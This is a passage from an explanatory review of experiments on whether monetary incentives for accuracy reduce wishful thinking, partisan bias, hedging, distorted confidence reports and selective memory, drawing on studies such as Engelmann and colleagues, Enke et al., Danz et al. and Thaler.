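| 5 | 600 | Judge the tilt of a pattern | Loss of £0.50, or missing a gain of £0.50 | £1 | 14 points with losses, −5 with gains |

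In the first four experiments, a threatening pattern brought the shock or loss one time in three. Participants' answers did not affect this, so they did best by answering as accurately as they could.

In the first three experiments, a larger bonus did not significantly reduce wishful thinking. In experiment 1, wishful thinking was 1.4 points lower with the €20 bonus than with the €1 bonus, a difference that could be due to chance. In experiment 2, it was 16.6 points with the £0.10 bonus and 17.0 points with the £8 bonus.

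Participants responded to a larger bonus by taking longer to answer, and they said they were concentrating harder, but they were no more accurate. With £8 at stake in experiment 2, they correctly identified 60.3% of the threatening patterns, compared with 71.2% of patterns on trials that carried no threat. This wishful thinking cost them 87 pence on average, or about ten minutes' pay on the platform where they were working.

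The bias does not look like expressive answering, since participants had no side to support. In experiment 1 they also reported their confidence, under a payment rule that rewarded honesty, and it showed a bias of similar size. Participants do not seem to have been giving the safe answer to ward off losses either. In experiments 2 to 4, wishful thinking was 8.3 points among the 81% who understood that their answers had no effect on the losses and 9.7 points among the others, a difference that could be due to chance.

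Engelmann and colleagues conclude that people do not weigh the money when they deceive themselves. The bonus results alone can't establish this, because a very large λ would also make the bonus unimportant. The results on threat size are harder for the price theory to explain. In experiment 2, raising the possible loss from £0.10 to £5 increased participants' anxiety from 3.39 to 4.15 on a five-point scale, but wishful thinking rose by only 2.7 points, which could be due to chance. The theory predicts a clear increase whatever the value of λ, even if losing £5 doesn't feel fifty times as bad as losing £0.10.

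### When effort improves the evidence

In the first three experiments, the patterns disappeared before participants could study them. In experiment 4, the dots stayed on the screen for up to 40 seconds, so participants could count them. The larger bonus now raised accuracy by about 1.6 points. It did not significantly reduce wishful thinking overall, but its effect depended on whether participants counted.

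| Said they counted the dots | Share of participants | Average time per answer | Wishful thinking with the larger bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 53% | 3.1 seconds | No lower |
| Sometimes | 38% | 6.0 seconds | Significantly lower |
| Always | 9% | 14.4 seconds | Little with either bonus |

Someone who has counted 54 blue dots and 46 red ones can hardly persuade himself that most are red. Participants who always counted were right 88% of the time, compared with 73% for those who never counted. This is the best evidence in the five experiments that payment can remove wishful thinking, but it is weaker than the evidence that payment often fails to do so, because participants chose whether to count and only 36 always did. A firmer test would let a randomly chosen group count and show everyone else the dots for a fraction of a second.

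Other results also suggest that clear evidence limits wishful thinking. In each of the first four experiments, participants showed more wishful thinking when the task was harder. In experiment 1, it was about 8 points for the hardest patterns and about 2.5 points for the others. The original formula also predicts this, because a clearer pattern means a larger λ, so the effect of difficulty does not count against the price theory.

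To fit all their results, Engelmann and colleagues proposed a revised model in which self-deception costs nothing up to a certain limit and is impossible beyond it. If the limit is L, a person who dreads the outcome shifts her belief by the full L, and wishful thinking is

W = 2L.

The limit in this formula depends only on how clear the evidence is, not on the prize or the size of the threat. Suppose a quick glance allows a shift of 0.08 and a careful count allows 0.02. Wishful thinking is then 16 points after a glance and 4 points after a count, whether the bonus is £0.10 or £8. A larger bonus therefore reduces wishful thinking only if it persuades people to count.

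In the revised model, self-deception is nearly automatic. The model is compatible with Caplan's idea that people think with more discipline when mistakes have worse consequences for them, provided that the discipline gets them better evidence. But Engelmann and colleagues devised it after the original model had failed, so its fit with these experiments is not independent support for it.

### Gains, hedging and the price of wheat

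Experiment 5 tested whether people think as wishfully about gains as about losses. Half the participants started with £16 and lost £0.50 whenever one type of pattern appeared. The other half started with nothing and gained £0.50 whenever one type appeared. Over 32 trials, both groups could expect to end up with £8.

The loss group showed 14 points of wishful thinking. In the gain group, the bias reversed, and participants were about 5 points more accurate when the pattern brought no gain. They reported less anxiety and more excitement than the loss group. Engelmann and colleagues infer that fear drives wishful thinking more strongly than hope does.

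But the reversal may not reflect what participants believed. Suppose someone cannot tell which pattern appeared, and the £1 accuracy bonus depends on this trial. If he answers "gain", he ends up with either £1.50 or nothing, and if he answers "no gain", he ends up with either £0.50 or £1. Both answers are worth £0.75 on average, but the second is safer. Choosing the safer answer for that reason is called hedging, and it can lead someone who expects good news to report bad news as insurance.

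Consistent with hedging, the reversal was small and not significant among participants who described themselves as risk-seeking. But participants facing losses could have hedged in the same way, by reporting a loss and collecting the bonus if they were right. Since they did the opposite, hedging can explain the reversal only if people are less likely to think of it when they face losses. Engelmann and colleagues suggest they are, because they would have to set a possible bonus against a possible loss.

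Hedging also complicates an earlier test of the price theory. In *Wishful Thinking*, Mayraz (2011) showed 145 Oxford students charts of past wheat prices and asked them to predict a later price, somewhere between £4,000 and £16,000. He randomly assigned them to be farmers, who earned more if the price was high, or bakers, who earned more if it was low. Everyone could also earn a bonus for accuracy. A cautious farmer has a reason to predict a low price, so that the bonus offsets low earnings if the price is low, and a cautious baker has a reason to predict a high one. Farmers nevertheless predicted prices £452 higher than bakers did. This figure excludes 13 students who admitted they had not always reported their best guess; with them included, the difference was £390.

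Mayraz used the experiment to compare Brunnermeier and Parker's theory with one of his own. Let k be the amount a participant gains for each unit by which the price moves in his favor, v the variance of his honest forecast (which is larger when the chart leaves more doubt), and a the size of the accuracy bonus. In Brunnermeier and Parker's theory, he shifts his forecast in the profitable direction by

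hkv/a,

where h is larger for people who care more about pleasant anticipation. In Mayraz's theory, wishful thinking is a flaw in the way people form beliefs, not a bargain they strike. A price seems more probable to a person the more he would gain from it, and the shift is

ψkv,

where ψ measures how optimistic he is. The bonus appears only in the first formula. According to that formula, a bonus five times as large should reduce the bias to a fifth.

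The bias was £298 when the largest possible bonus was £1 and £645 when it was £5. The increase could be due to chance, but the results were clearly inconsistent with a fall to one fifth. The bias was larger for the charts that left more doubt (£635) than for the others (£269), as both theories predict.

Mayraz's experiment does not rule out a small effect of payment. In the formula that Engelmann and colleagues tested, with λ at 10, raising the prize from 1 to 5 reduces wishful thinking by only 16%, and Mayraz's sample was far too small to detect that.

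More seriously, Huseynov, Taylor and Martinez (2022, *Farmers and Bakers*) failed to replicate the basic finding. They ran a modified version online with 181 people and found the opposite effect, as bakers predicted prices $427 higher than farmers did. Compared with a third group that had no stake in the price, farmers predicted $238 less and bakers $189 more. Only farmers with a high tolerance for risk were optimistic.

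The link with risk tolerance suggests hedging, but the only payments Huseynov and colleagues describe are $8 for taking part and $10 for an accurate forecast. If the profits were imaginary, participants had nothing to hedge and little reason for wishful thinking. The two experiments also used different charts and different bonus rules, so it is hard to tell why their results differ. Huseynov and colleagues offered everyone the same accuracy payment, so their experiment does not test the price theory. But it does cast doubt on whether Mayraz had found a reliable bias whose response to payment he could measure.

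The same team found an optimistic bias among cattle producers who watched videos of bulls and predicted their market price. The bias disappeared when the producers also received breeding data about each bull. The accuracy reward was the same with and without the data, so the better evidence seems to have corrected the forecasts.

### Football fans and Argentine voters

The wheat charts meant nothing to participants outside the experiment, whereas football fans care deeply about their teams and know a lot about them. When Simmons and Massey offered fans $5 for a correct forecast, 81.0% picked their own team, compared with 75.7% when the offer was $50.

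Las Vegas oddsmakers favored the teams of 54.5% of these fans, so well-informed, unbiased fans would have picked their own team about that often. The fans exceeded that rate by about 27 percentage points with the smaller prize and about 21 with the larger one. The difference could be due to chance, but with some 400 fans in the comparison, the larger prize could also have reduced the excess by as much as 13 points. Simmons and Massey think a small share of fans probably picked their team without fully believing in it. Most of the optimism remained with the larger prize, though, and fans offered $50 were still much more likely to pick their own team than people with no stake in the game.

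The football result does not fit well with the idea that people drop a bias once effort can bring them better evidence. Fans took the survey online and could have looked up the bookmakers' favorite in a minute. Either few did, even for $50, or they looked and disagreed with the odds. Experience does not seem to remove the bias either, since the fans in *Hope Over Experience* (Massey, Simmons and Armor, 2011) were still optimistic at the end of the season. After a defeat, fans can see that their forecast was wrong, but the result of the next game is still quite uncertain.

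Engelmann and colleagues summarize three other studies, which had mixed results. Coutts (2019) found wishful thinking in only one of three tasks, and higher rewards for accuracy did not reduce it. Lench and Ditto (2008) found that incentives had no effect on optimism about misfortunes people may face in life. Armor and Sackett (2006), by contrast, found that people were less optimistic about real events than about hypothetical ones. The price theory predicts this, since a mistaken belief about a hypothetical event has no consequences. But a real event also gives people a reason to think about the details and prepare for disappointment, so the difference need not come from the consequences of error.

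The clearest reduction in this group comes from *Motivated Forecasts* (Marino Fages, 2024), which surveyed 1,162 students and alumni of an Argentine university in the week before the presidential vote of October 2023, when prices were rising by about 12% a month. Participants forecast inflation, unemployment and exchange rates for the first months of the next presidency, once for each candidate who might win. Everyone could win one of thirty $100 prizes. Half could earn extra chances through accurate economic forecasts, and the other half through accurate forecasts of unrelated matters such as football results and the temperature.

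In Marino Fages's experiment, paying people for accurate economic forecasts narrowed the gap between what they expected under different candidates. Payment mainly reduced pessimism about the candidates they opposed, not optimism about the one they supported. This supports the price theory, but voters who predict ruin under a rival may be showing support for their own candidate rather than saying what they believe, and payment discourages that too. The experiment did not measure beliefs separately from forecasts, so it cannot distinguish the two explanations.

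He also told a randomly chosen half of the participants the current figures for inflation and the other indicators. Their forecasts became less scattered, but the gaps between candidates stayed as wide. This is consistent with the finding that clear evidence restrains wishful thinking, because voters couldn't tell from the current inflation rate which candidate would bring it down, so their wishes could still influence that judgment.

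### From no payment to some payment

The studies differ in what they compared with the larger payment.

| Study | Lower payment for accuracy | Higher payment for accuracy | Bias with the higher payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engelmann and colleagues, experiments 1 to 3 | £0.05, £0.10 or €1 | £10, £8 or €20 | Not significantly lower |
| Engelmann and colleagues, experiment 4 | £0.05 | £10 | Lower among people who sometimes counted |
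| Mayraz | Up to £1 | Up to £5 | Not lower |
| Simmons and Massey | $5 | $50 | Slightly lower, possibly by chance |
| Marino Fages | Nothing for economic forecasts | Extra chances of winning $100 | Lower |

Only Marino Fages compared payment with no payment for the forecasts in question. The political experiments that found large reductions, some with payments of less than a dollar, made the same kind of comparison.

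One explanation is that a small payment stops most of the cheering and carelessness, and larger payments do not reduce the sincere bias that remains. Under the price theory, each increase in the payment should reduce the bias further. The results for shocks, losses and football fit the first explanation better, at least for sums up to about $50, though much larger stakes might still have an effect. The comparison is confounded by topic, because the studies that started from no payment were mostly about politics and the others were not. An experiment could settle the question by offering nothing, a few cents or a large sum for the same judgement about a feared outcome.

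Even if money does not directly reduce self-deception, it can buy better evidence. Mayraz points out that people with a lot at stake have a reason to invest in information, which will reduce their wishful thinking whether or not they intend it to. Engelmann and colleagues cite a study in which payment reduced bias in what people remembered. But in finance, politics and war, well-informed experts often disagree, which Mayraz takes as a sign that much of the uncertainty will remain however much anyone spends. People in those fields could want accuracy, pay for the best information available and still be uncertain enough to believe what they hope is true.

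## Larger stakes and different payment rules

In the experiments described so far, a correct answer was rarely worth more than $50. People might overcome their biases if a mistake could cost them a month's income. The payment rule may also matter, since some rules give people a reason to report something other than what they believe.

*The Effects of Financial Incentives in Experiments* (Camerer and Hogarth, 1999) reviewed 74 studies that varied how much participants could earn by performing well, in tasks ranging from memory tests to bargaining. The most common result was no change in average performance. But payment often made answers less scattered, probably because fewer participants gave careless, extreme ones.

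Camerer and Hogarth explain when payment helps by comparing thinking to factory production, with effort as the labor and knowledge and skills as the capital. Payment can increase effort immediately, but people usually need teaching or practice to gain skills. Payment should therefore help most when people have the skills for a task but are not yet trying hard.

Libby and Lipe showed participants 28 items that accountants might look for when auditing a firm. Participants who earned money for each item they recalled remembered 12.0 of them, while those paid a flat fee remembered 9.8. When participants only had to recognize the items in a new list, payment made little difference (16.3 against 15.8), probably because extra effort does little to help people recognize things.

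Effort can also make performance worse. Arkes, Dawes and Christensen asked people to use students' grades to predict who had won honors. They gave participants a simple formula that was right 70% of the time and warned them that it was hard to beat. Unpaid participants mostly used the formula and got 66% right. Participants who earned 10 cents per correct prediction were more likely to rely on their own judgment, and got 63% right.

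In the studies Camerer and Hogarth counted, introducing payment changed performance more often than increasing the amount did. The experiments on wishful thinking and politics show the same pattern, and the wide range of tasks in these studies makes politics alone a less likely explanation. But Camerer and Hogarth used studies they happened to know, along with some from leading economics journals, so this is only a rough generalization.

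Payment also changed answers that had little to do with effort. In one study, 31% of people said they would buy a product such as a juicer or a calculator, but only 9% bought one when they had to pay. Camerer and Hogarth suggest that people give up some other goals, such as pleasing the experimenter, when money is at stake. Payment may discourage expressive answering in the same way.

### A month's income for a correct answer

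In *Cognitive Biases*, Enke, Gneezy and colleagues (2023) tested much larger payments on 1,236 university students in Nairobi. Each student first answered two questions without a bonus. The researchers then offered a bonus of either 130 Kenyan shillings (about $1.30) or 13,000 shillings (about $130) for two questions of a different kind. The larger bonus was more than the median student's monthly income.

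The questions tested four well-known errors:

- **Trusting a first impression.** A bat and a ball cost 110 shillings together, and the bat costs 100 more than the ball. Many people say that the ball costs 10 shillings, but the bat would then cost 110 and the total would be 120. The answer is 5.
- **Neglecting the base rate.** About 1% of women screened at age 40 have breast cancer. The test detects 80% of cancers but also gives a positive result for 9.6% of women without cancer. Among 1,000 women, about 8 with cancer and 95 without it will test positive, so a woman with a positive result has a chance of about 8 in 103, or 7.8%. Most people give a much higher figure.
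- **Checking the wrong evidence.** Four cards show 3, 8, green and brown. Participants have to choose which cards to turn over to test the claim that every card with an even number is green on the other side. The right choices are 8 and brown, but people often turn over green, which cannot disprove the claim.
- **Anchoring.** People's estimates of an unknown quantity move towards a number they have just seen, even an irrelevant one.

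The researchers also used more intuitive versions of the cancer and card problems. The cancer problem gave counts of women instead of percentages, and the card problem used a rule about the drinking age instead of one about numbers and colors.

| Task | Correct with $1.30 bonus | Change with $130 bonus | Extra time with $130 bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| First impressions | 38% | +9.9 points | 35% |
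| Base rates, abstract | 11% | −2.7 points | 47% |
| Base rates, intuitive | 25% | +7.5 points | 52% |
| Cards, abstract | 19% | −4.8 points | 30% |
| Cards, intuitive | 59% | +2.8 points | 28% |

Only the improvement on first impressions was statistically significant. The larger bonus did not reduce anchoring either, although students spent 24% longer on the anchoring questions. The sample was large enough to rule out gains of more than 3 or 4 points on the abstract problems, but not gains of 14 to 18 points on the intuitive ones.

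Enke and colleagues had asked 68 experimental economists and Harvard students to predict the results. On average, the forecasters expected performance to improve by about 25% with the small bonus and by another 25% with the large one.

The students clearly wanted the money, since they worked longer for it. Enke and colleagues conclude that most of them lacked the right way of looking at the problem. Checking the price of the bat and ball will show that 10 shillings is wrong, even to someone without a better method, but a person who has never learned to combine a base rate with a test result has no similar way to catch a mistake. Similarly, a larger bonus reduced wishful thinking about colored dots mainly among people who sometimes counted the dots.

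These errors mostly reflect a lack of skill, since the students had no reason to hope that a woman had cancer or that a ball cost 10 shillings. The experiment therefore cannot show whether a month's income would overcome a wish for a particular answer to be true. But it does show that a bias can survive a large payment without such a wish, so a bias that persists despite payment is not necessarily motivated.

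### Knowing which way to correct

The anchoring questions show why effort may fail even on a task that looks simple. Enke and colleagues had each student produce an arbitrary number, either about 20 or about 80, and then estimate quantities such as how many minutes light takes to travel from the Sun to Jupiter. A student who starts from 80 may know that the number is irrelevant but not know whether the true answer is higher or lower.

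Simmons, LeBoeuf and Nelson (2010), in *The Effect of Accuracy Motivation on Anchoring and Adjustment*, found that people were often unsure which way to move from an anchor, and many thought they had already moved too far. Giving them a reason to be accurate, such as payment, moved their final estimates further from the anchor only when they knew which direction was right. For example, someone who knows that water boils below 100°C on a high mountain can use extra effort to keep lowering their estimate from 100°C.

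People can move further from an anchor without becoming more accurate, and they don't want to believe an anchor the way they want to believe a motivated conclusion. But the result suggests why payment may also fail against motivated reasoning. A fan who thinks his forecast is already impartial doesn't know that he should lower it, and he won't learn this by trying harder.

In 1997, Linda Babcock and George Loewenstein reviewed experiments in which a self-serving bias cost people money. Pairs of participants read the same file about a real lawsuit in Texas, in which an injured motorcyclist sued a driver for $100,000. One played the motorcyclist and the other the driver, and they tried to agree on a settlement. Delay cost both of them money, and if they failed to agree, a judge's decision determined the payment.

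Before negotiating, participants predicted the judge's award and could earn a small bonus for accuracy. Those playing the motorcyclist predicted about $14,500 more than those playing the driver. When participants knew their roles before reading the file, 28% of pairs failed to settle, compared with 6% when they learned their roles afterwards. Knowing their side in advance seems to have affected how they interpreted the evidence.

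The bias persisted despite the bonus and the cost of failing to agree, although the researchers did not test whether a larger bonus would have reduced it. In a later experiment, pairs settled more often after learning about the bias and listing the weaknesses of their own case. They then knew in which direction to correct, like the participants who knew which way to move from an anchor.

### Hedging a stake in the outcome

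A payment rule can also distort how people report beliefs they already hold. Hedging against a bad outcome, for example, can make a biased belief look unbiased.

Suppose a researcher promises a participant $10 if the home team wins a match. The evidence gives the team a 50% chance, but wishful thinking has raised the participant's belief to 60%. For his forecast, he also earns $10 minus $10 times his Brier score. His total earnings depend on what he reports:

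| Reported chance of a home win | Earnings if the team wins | Earnings if the team loses | Average, given his belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | $18.40 | $6.40 | $13.60 |
| 50% | $17.50 | $7.50 | $13.50 |
| 40% | $16.40 | $8.40 | $13.20 |

Reporting 50% costs him 10 cents on average and leaves him $1.10 better off if the team loses. If he is cautious, he may accept that trade. His forecast would then match the evidence, and the researcher would conclude that he was unbiased, although his belief is still 10 points too high. A more cautious participant might report 40% and appear pessimistic.

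One solution is to choose at random, after the match, whether to pay the participant for the result or for his forecast. He then cannot use the forecast to hedge against a defeat.

A cautious person may still prefer to report 50%, because it earns $7.50 whatever happens. Economists developed the binarized scoring rule to remove this temptation. It pays in chances of winning a fixed prize. Because the participant either wins the prize or does not, even someone who dislikes risk should, in theory, maximize the chance of winning by reporting honestly. The rule does not remove hedging against an outside stake, however, since the same prize may matter more to someone who has just lost money.

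### When explaining the rule makes reports worse

In *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022) tested whether the binarized rule makes people honest in practice. Participants read the probability that a computer had selected a red urn rather than a blue one. They then had to report this probability, which only required repeating the number.

If a participant reported a probability q, the chance of winning $8 was 1 − (1 − q)² if the urn was red and 1 − q² if it was blue. When the true probability of red was 80%, the chances were:

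| Report | Chance of winning if red | Chance of winning if blue | Overall chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 96% | 36% | 84% |
| 70% | 91% | 51% | 83% |
| 60% | 84% | 64% | 80% |
| 50% | 75% | 75% | 75% |

Reporting honestly gives the best overall chance of winning, but reporting 70% lowers that chance by only one percentage point. If the urn is blue, reporting 70% raises the chance of winning from 36% to 51%.

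The researchers told all participants that their most accurate guess would give them the best chance of winning, but varied what else each group of about 60 people knew about the payment rule.

| Further information about the payment | False reports | False reports when the true probability was not 50% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.7% | 20.3% |
| A description of the procedure, without worked figures | 24.5% | 27.8% |
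| The exact chances, and a calculator for the overall chance | 32.5% | 39.8% |
| The exact chances only | 41.5% | 52.8% |

Participants who saw only the exact chances misreported about twice as often as those with no further information, and their false reports tended towards 50%. Another group began without the figures but saw the chance of winning they had earned after each round. False reports in that group rose from 21.7% in the first two rounds to 34.2% in the last two.

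Misunderstanding explains part of the effect, since participants misreported less when a calculator combined the two chances for them. Other participants may have disliked having a low chance in one of the two cases. One explained that reporting 50% gave a 75% chance of the prize whichever urn the computer had selected.

All the groups faced the same payment rule, so the experiment does not show that payment makes people less truthful. It shows that details of a sound rule can do so. In *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"*, Agyeah, Samad and Drujano-Ochoa confirmed the pull towards 50% by reanalyzing the original data, though they did not run a new experiment. Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon compared several complex payment rules online with simply asking people, without payment for accuracy. The rules' theoretical advantages did not always produce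 better data, according to *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?*

The pull towards 50% can make people seem less overconfident than they are. Suppose someone is 90% confident in a claim when the evidence supports 80%. If the payment rule leads him to report 80%, his report is better calibrated but his belief is unchanged, so the payment has masked his bias.

Danz and colleagues show how this could mislead researchers. They asked people how likely they were to come first in an arithmetic contest. Among those who did not see the exact chances, men put their probability of winning about 15 points higher than women who had performed equally well. Among those who saw them, the gap was 4 points and could have been due to chance. With only 142 participants, the difference between the two gaps could also be due to chance, but its direction fits the earlier results. Men's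 reports were further from the center, so they had more room to move towards it.

### Gains, losses and confidence

The prospect of money may change how confident people feel, even when they report honestly. Maël Lebreton and colleagues (2018) asked people to make difficult visual judgements and rate their confidence in each one. The payment rule rewarded accurate confidence ratings, and the researchers varied the size of the payment and whether participants stood to gain or lose money.

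Larger monetary stakes, whether gains or losses, made people's confidence more accurate in some respects. But the prospect of a gain also made people more confident, and the prospect of a loss made them less confident. Hoven, Brunner and colleagues (2022) report in *Motivational signals disrupt metacognitive signals in the human ventromedial prefrontal cortex* that these shifts occurred even when the judgements were similarly difficult.

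A payment can help people tell their right answers from their wrong ones while making them too confident in both. Suppose someone is right 70% of the time and their average confidence is 75%. If a possible gain raises their average confidence to 80%, their calibration gets worse. If a possible loss lowers it to 70%, their calibration improves, although they may be no better at telling which answers are right.

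In the University of Amsterdam's *Monetary incentives influence confidence judgements* (2018), Lebreton and colleagues think that the prospect of money may alter people's emotional state, and with it their confidence. Wishful thinking is a less likely explanation, because people who will lose money if they are wrong should hope that they are right, which would make them more confident, not less. The effect may depend partly on whether people made the judgement themselves, since Salem-Garcia, Massoni and Lebreton found a smaller bias when people had not made a choice, in *Monetary incentives bias confidence judgements less in the absence of choice* (2024).

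### Payment for seeming truthful

The payments discussed so far depended on the facts, or at least on an answer key. Other rewards depend on what an audience thinks, such as approval on social media or the human ratings used to train a language model. Rathje and colleagues found that people became less accurate when they could also earn money by guessing what their party would like. A speaker who knows the truth may face a similar conflict if the audience does not want to hear it.

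*The Supply of Motivated Beliefs* (Thaler, 2021) recruited 750 American social media users, split evenly between Democrats and Republicans, and made half of them senders and half receivers. In one question, receivers estimated the chance that undocumented immigrants in Texas had a higher violent crime rate than American citizens. The sender learned the correct answer and chose whether to send the receiver a true or false message about it. The receiver then rated how likely the message was to be true, and could earn money for rating it accurately.

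Thaler randomly assigned some senders to earn more when receivers rated their messages as truthful. Other senders' pay did not depend on the ratings. Ten randomly drawn participants received a bonus of $10 or $100, and a high rating improved the chance of the larger sum for senders whose pay depended on ratings. A single rating was therefore worth well under a dollar on average.

Paying senders to seem truthful made them send more false messages. Unpaid senders sent false messages about a fifth of the time, and payment raised that rate by 7.3 percentage points, or about a third. The increase was 10.7 points when the false answer suited the receiver's party. Among unpaid senders, 43% never sent a false message, compared with 21% of paid senders.

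Senders also chose a message for each level of prior belief the receiver might have held, so Thaler could separate the effect of party from the effect of prior belief. With prior belief held constant, paid senders were 7.1 points more likely to lie when the lie suited the receiver's party than when the truth did. For unpaid senders the difference was close to zero.

Thaler explains this with a model in which senders value honesty but expect receivers to trust welcome news more than unwelcome news. Let τ be what honesty is worth to the sender, γ what a rating of 100% is worth, and d the amount by which she expects a welcome lie to outscore an unwelcome truth. She lies if

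γd > τ.

Suppose a rating of 100% is worth $10 and she expects the lie to score 30 points higher. Lying then earns her $3 more, so she tells the truth only if honesty is worth at least $3 to her. Doubling the payment raises that threshold to $6, so a larger payment for seeming truthful gives her a stronger reason to lie.

Senders overestimated how partisan receivers were. On average, they predicted that receivers with no prior leaning would rate welcome messages 30 points higher than unwelcome ones. In the group with paid senders, the actual gap was about 11 points, and part of that reflected receivers' prior beliefs.

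The lies have another possible explanation. Senders might have thought that receivers would suspect them of slanting messages against the receiver's party. Even an unbiased receiver with that suspicion would find a message that favored the party more credible. Thaler therefore ran a second experiment, in which receivers judged messages from a computer and 500 senders chose which of two messages to back. Paid senders earned more if the receiver thought their message was the true one.

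In the second experiment, payment raised the share of false choices by 8.5 percentage points. Paid senders were 14.5 percentage points more likely to choose the false message when it suited the receiver's party than when the true message did. Since their choices did not affect what receivers saw, the false choices were predictions about what receivers would believe, not lies. The experiment is good evidence that senders expected receivers to engage in motivated reasoning, but the first is better evidence that senders were willing to deceive people because of it.

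Payment did not need to change what senders believed in either experiment, because Thaler had told them the correct answers. In the first experiment, payment made the beliefs they stated less accurate, but what they actually believed could stay the same. Receivers knew how senders earned money and had practiced the sender's role themselves, yet they rated messages from paid senders as no less truthful than messages from unpaid ones.

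## Information search, memory and self-persuasion

The senders in Thaler's experiments knew the correct answer because he had told them. People usually have to find it themselves, and their wishes can interfere long before anyone asks what they believe. Someone who says in a survey that unemployment is rising has already chosen a news source, interpreted its reports, forgotten some of them and perhaps defended the rest in an argument. Researchers normally pay only for the final answer, but a person who wants the money also has a reason to choose a better source and remember unwelcome news, because both make a correct answer more likely.

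### Choosing a source

Peterson and Iyengar (2021), in *Partisan Gaps in Political Information and Information‐Seeking Behavior*, let Americans search for information before answering each factual question and paid some of them for correct answers. Payment narrowed the gap between Democrats' and Republicans' answers modestly, by about a third according to Rholes and Wabitsch. It had no effect on partisan differences in the information people looked for.

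Peterson and Iyengar compared their survey with records of the same people's web browsing and found similar partisan differences in both. This suggests that respondents weren't choosing partisan sources in the survey just to show which side they were on. Peterson and Iyengar conclude that partisans look for news that suits them and sincerely believe what they find.

*Partisan reasoning in a high stakes environment* reports a repeat of the design during the COVID-19 pandemic. In July 2020, 1,447 Democratic and Republican supporters answered five questions about the virus, such as whether official figures exaggerated the number of deaths. Before each question, they chose one of five real news reports to read. There was one each from the left-leaning Huffington Post, CNN, *The New York Times*, a right-leaning outlet (Fox News or Breitbart) and a public health expert. Some respondents earned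 25 cents or $1 for each correct answer, but nobody earned anything for their choice of report.

Among unpaid respondents, Republicans were 34 percentage points more likely than Democrats to choose the right-leaning source and 9 points less likely to choose the expert. The parties' rates of correct answers differed by an average of 29 points. The respondents later went through the same steps for questions on unemployment, climate change and other political topics, where the average difference was 32 points. Payment raised the share of correct answers only slightly:

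| Topic | 25 cents per correct answer | $1 per correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 | +1 point (possibly chance) | +3 points |
| Other political topics | +5 points | +4 points |

Payment made no meaningful difference to which reports people chose on either set of topics, so the bias in their choice of sources persisted but did not grow. The COVID-19 questions are a weak test of whether bias relocates, because payment hardly improved the answers and so removed little bias that could have moved elsewhere. The other topics are a somewhat better test, because payment improved those answers more.

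Payment also gave respondents less reason to change sources than to answer honestly. Suppose a better report would raise someone's chance of a correct answer from 50% to 60%. If a correct answer earns $1, switching is worth 10 cents, while someone who knows the right answer and gives the wrong one loses the full dollar. A Republican who trusts Fox News more than CNN would see no gain in switching. Some of the partisan reports left out the fact respondents needed, but they could not know this when they chose.

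Peterson and Iyengar acknowledge that people who only want to be accurate could produce the same pattern if they trust misleading sources. The persistent differences in source choice are therefore not clear evidence of motivated reasoning. Peterson also says in PsyPost's *The partisan divide in factual beliefs is not just insincere political cheerleading* that partisan differences might shrink further on topics where being wrong has very serious consequences.

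### Refusing a medical test

Huntington's disease, a hereditary brain disease that reduces healthy life expectancy to about 50, is a case where mistakes have serious consequences. The child of an affected parent has a 50% chance of inheriting it, and a genetic test shows with certainty whether someone carries the gene. In *Optimal Expectations and Limited Medical Testing*, Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey (2013) found that fewer than 10% of the at-risk people they studied took the test before they had symptoms, even though it takes little time and money.

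When Oster and colleagues did their research, no treatment could slow the disease, so a person might reasonably prefer uncertainty to taking the test. The evidence of bias is that untested people put their chance of having the disease much lower than it was, according to NBER's summary of the research, *Optimal Expectations and Limited Medical Testing* (2012). They also made decisions about matters such as retirement as if they did not have the disease, while people who knew they had it behaved differently.

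Oster and colleagues explain this with a theory like Brunnermeier and Parker's. Someone who hopes to be healthy at 70 can enjoy that prospect now, and a test might end that enjoyment. People at higher risk were more likely to take the test, which fits the theory because their hopeful plans were more likely to go wrong.

However, some of the optimism may be a symptom of the disease. *Impaired awareness in Huntington disease* is about how people with Huntington's can lose awareness of its effects on them. This could explain why people with early symptoms think they are well, but it does not easily explain why people without symptoms avoid the test.

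Nobody paid these people for accurate beliefs, so the study cannot show whether motivated reasoning persists or relocates when people are paid. But it does show that serious consequences may not be enough to make people look for the truth, even when it is easy to find. Paying them to estimate their own risk would leave the same problem, because they could give a better estimate from what they already knew and still refuse the test.

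### Reading and remembering unwelcome news

People who do look at the evidence may still resist it. Hubeny, Nahon and Gawronski (2026) randomly assigned participants to teams and found that they accepted information more readily when it suited their team, the Association for Psychological Science reports. Because assignment was random, differences in prior knowledge cannot explain the result. An offer of payment can influence this stage only if it comes before people read the evidence, as with the accuracy instructions that Kunda discussed.

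People who accept unwelcome evidence may not keep it in mind. In *The Dynamics of Motivated Beliefs*, Zimmermann (2020) tracked people's beliefs after they received feedback on a test of cognitive ability. Positive feedback had a lasting effect on beliefs, while the effect of negative feedback faded. People remembered the feedback accurately right after receiving it, but their memories were biased a month later. They had evidently understood the bad news when they received it, so misreading can't explain the later bias.

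Zimmermann also found that incentives for accurate beliefs reduced the bias. Selective memory seems to have caused much of that bias, so this is some of the best evidence that paying for a final answer can correct an earlier stage. People who can still retrieve the bad news may try to do so when they are paid for accuracy, and those who hear about the payment early enough may make a point of remembering the feedback. Neither would help someone who had lost the memory completely and had no record to consult.

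### Managers who misremember their results

Huffman, Raymond and Shvets (2022), in *Persistent Overconfidence and Biased Memory*, studied store managers at a food and beverage chain who had received detailed feedback for years and had strong financial reasons to use it. Every quarter, the company ranked them on profits, sales growth, customer service and an assessment by a regional manager. Managers received the full ranking and discussed it with their superiors. A typical bonus was worth 22% of base salary.

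In late 2015, the researchers asked managers which fifth of the ranking they would finish in that quarter, and offered about $22 for a correct prediction. They also asked managers to recall their rank in the second quarter, which they had learned about two months earlier. An answer within ten places of the true rank earned $1.50.

| Judgement | Too favorable | Accurate | Too unfavorable |
|---|---|---|---|
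| Prediction, compared with the actual result | 47% | 35% | 17% |
| Prediction, compared with a forecast from past results | 48% | 31% | 21% |
| Recalled rank | 56% | 20% | 24% |

A manager can make a reasonable prediction and then have a bad quarter, so the first row does not establish overconfidence. For the second row, Huffman and colleagues therefore built a statistical model that predicted each manager's result from the previous eight quarters. Only 77 managers had a long enough record for this comparison, but other models gave similar results. Managers with less than two years in the job predicted the right fifth 36% of the time, about as often as more experienced managers (35%).

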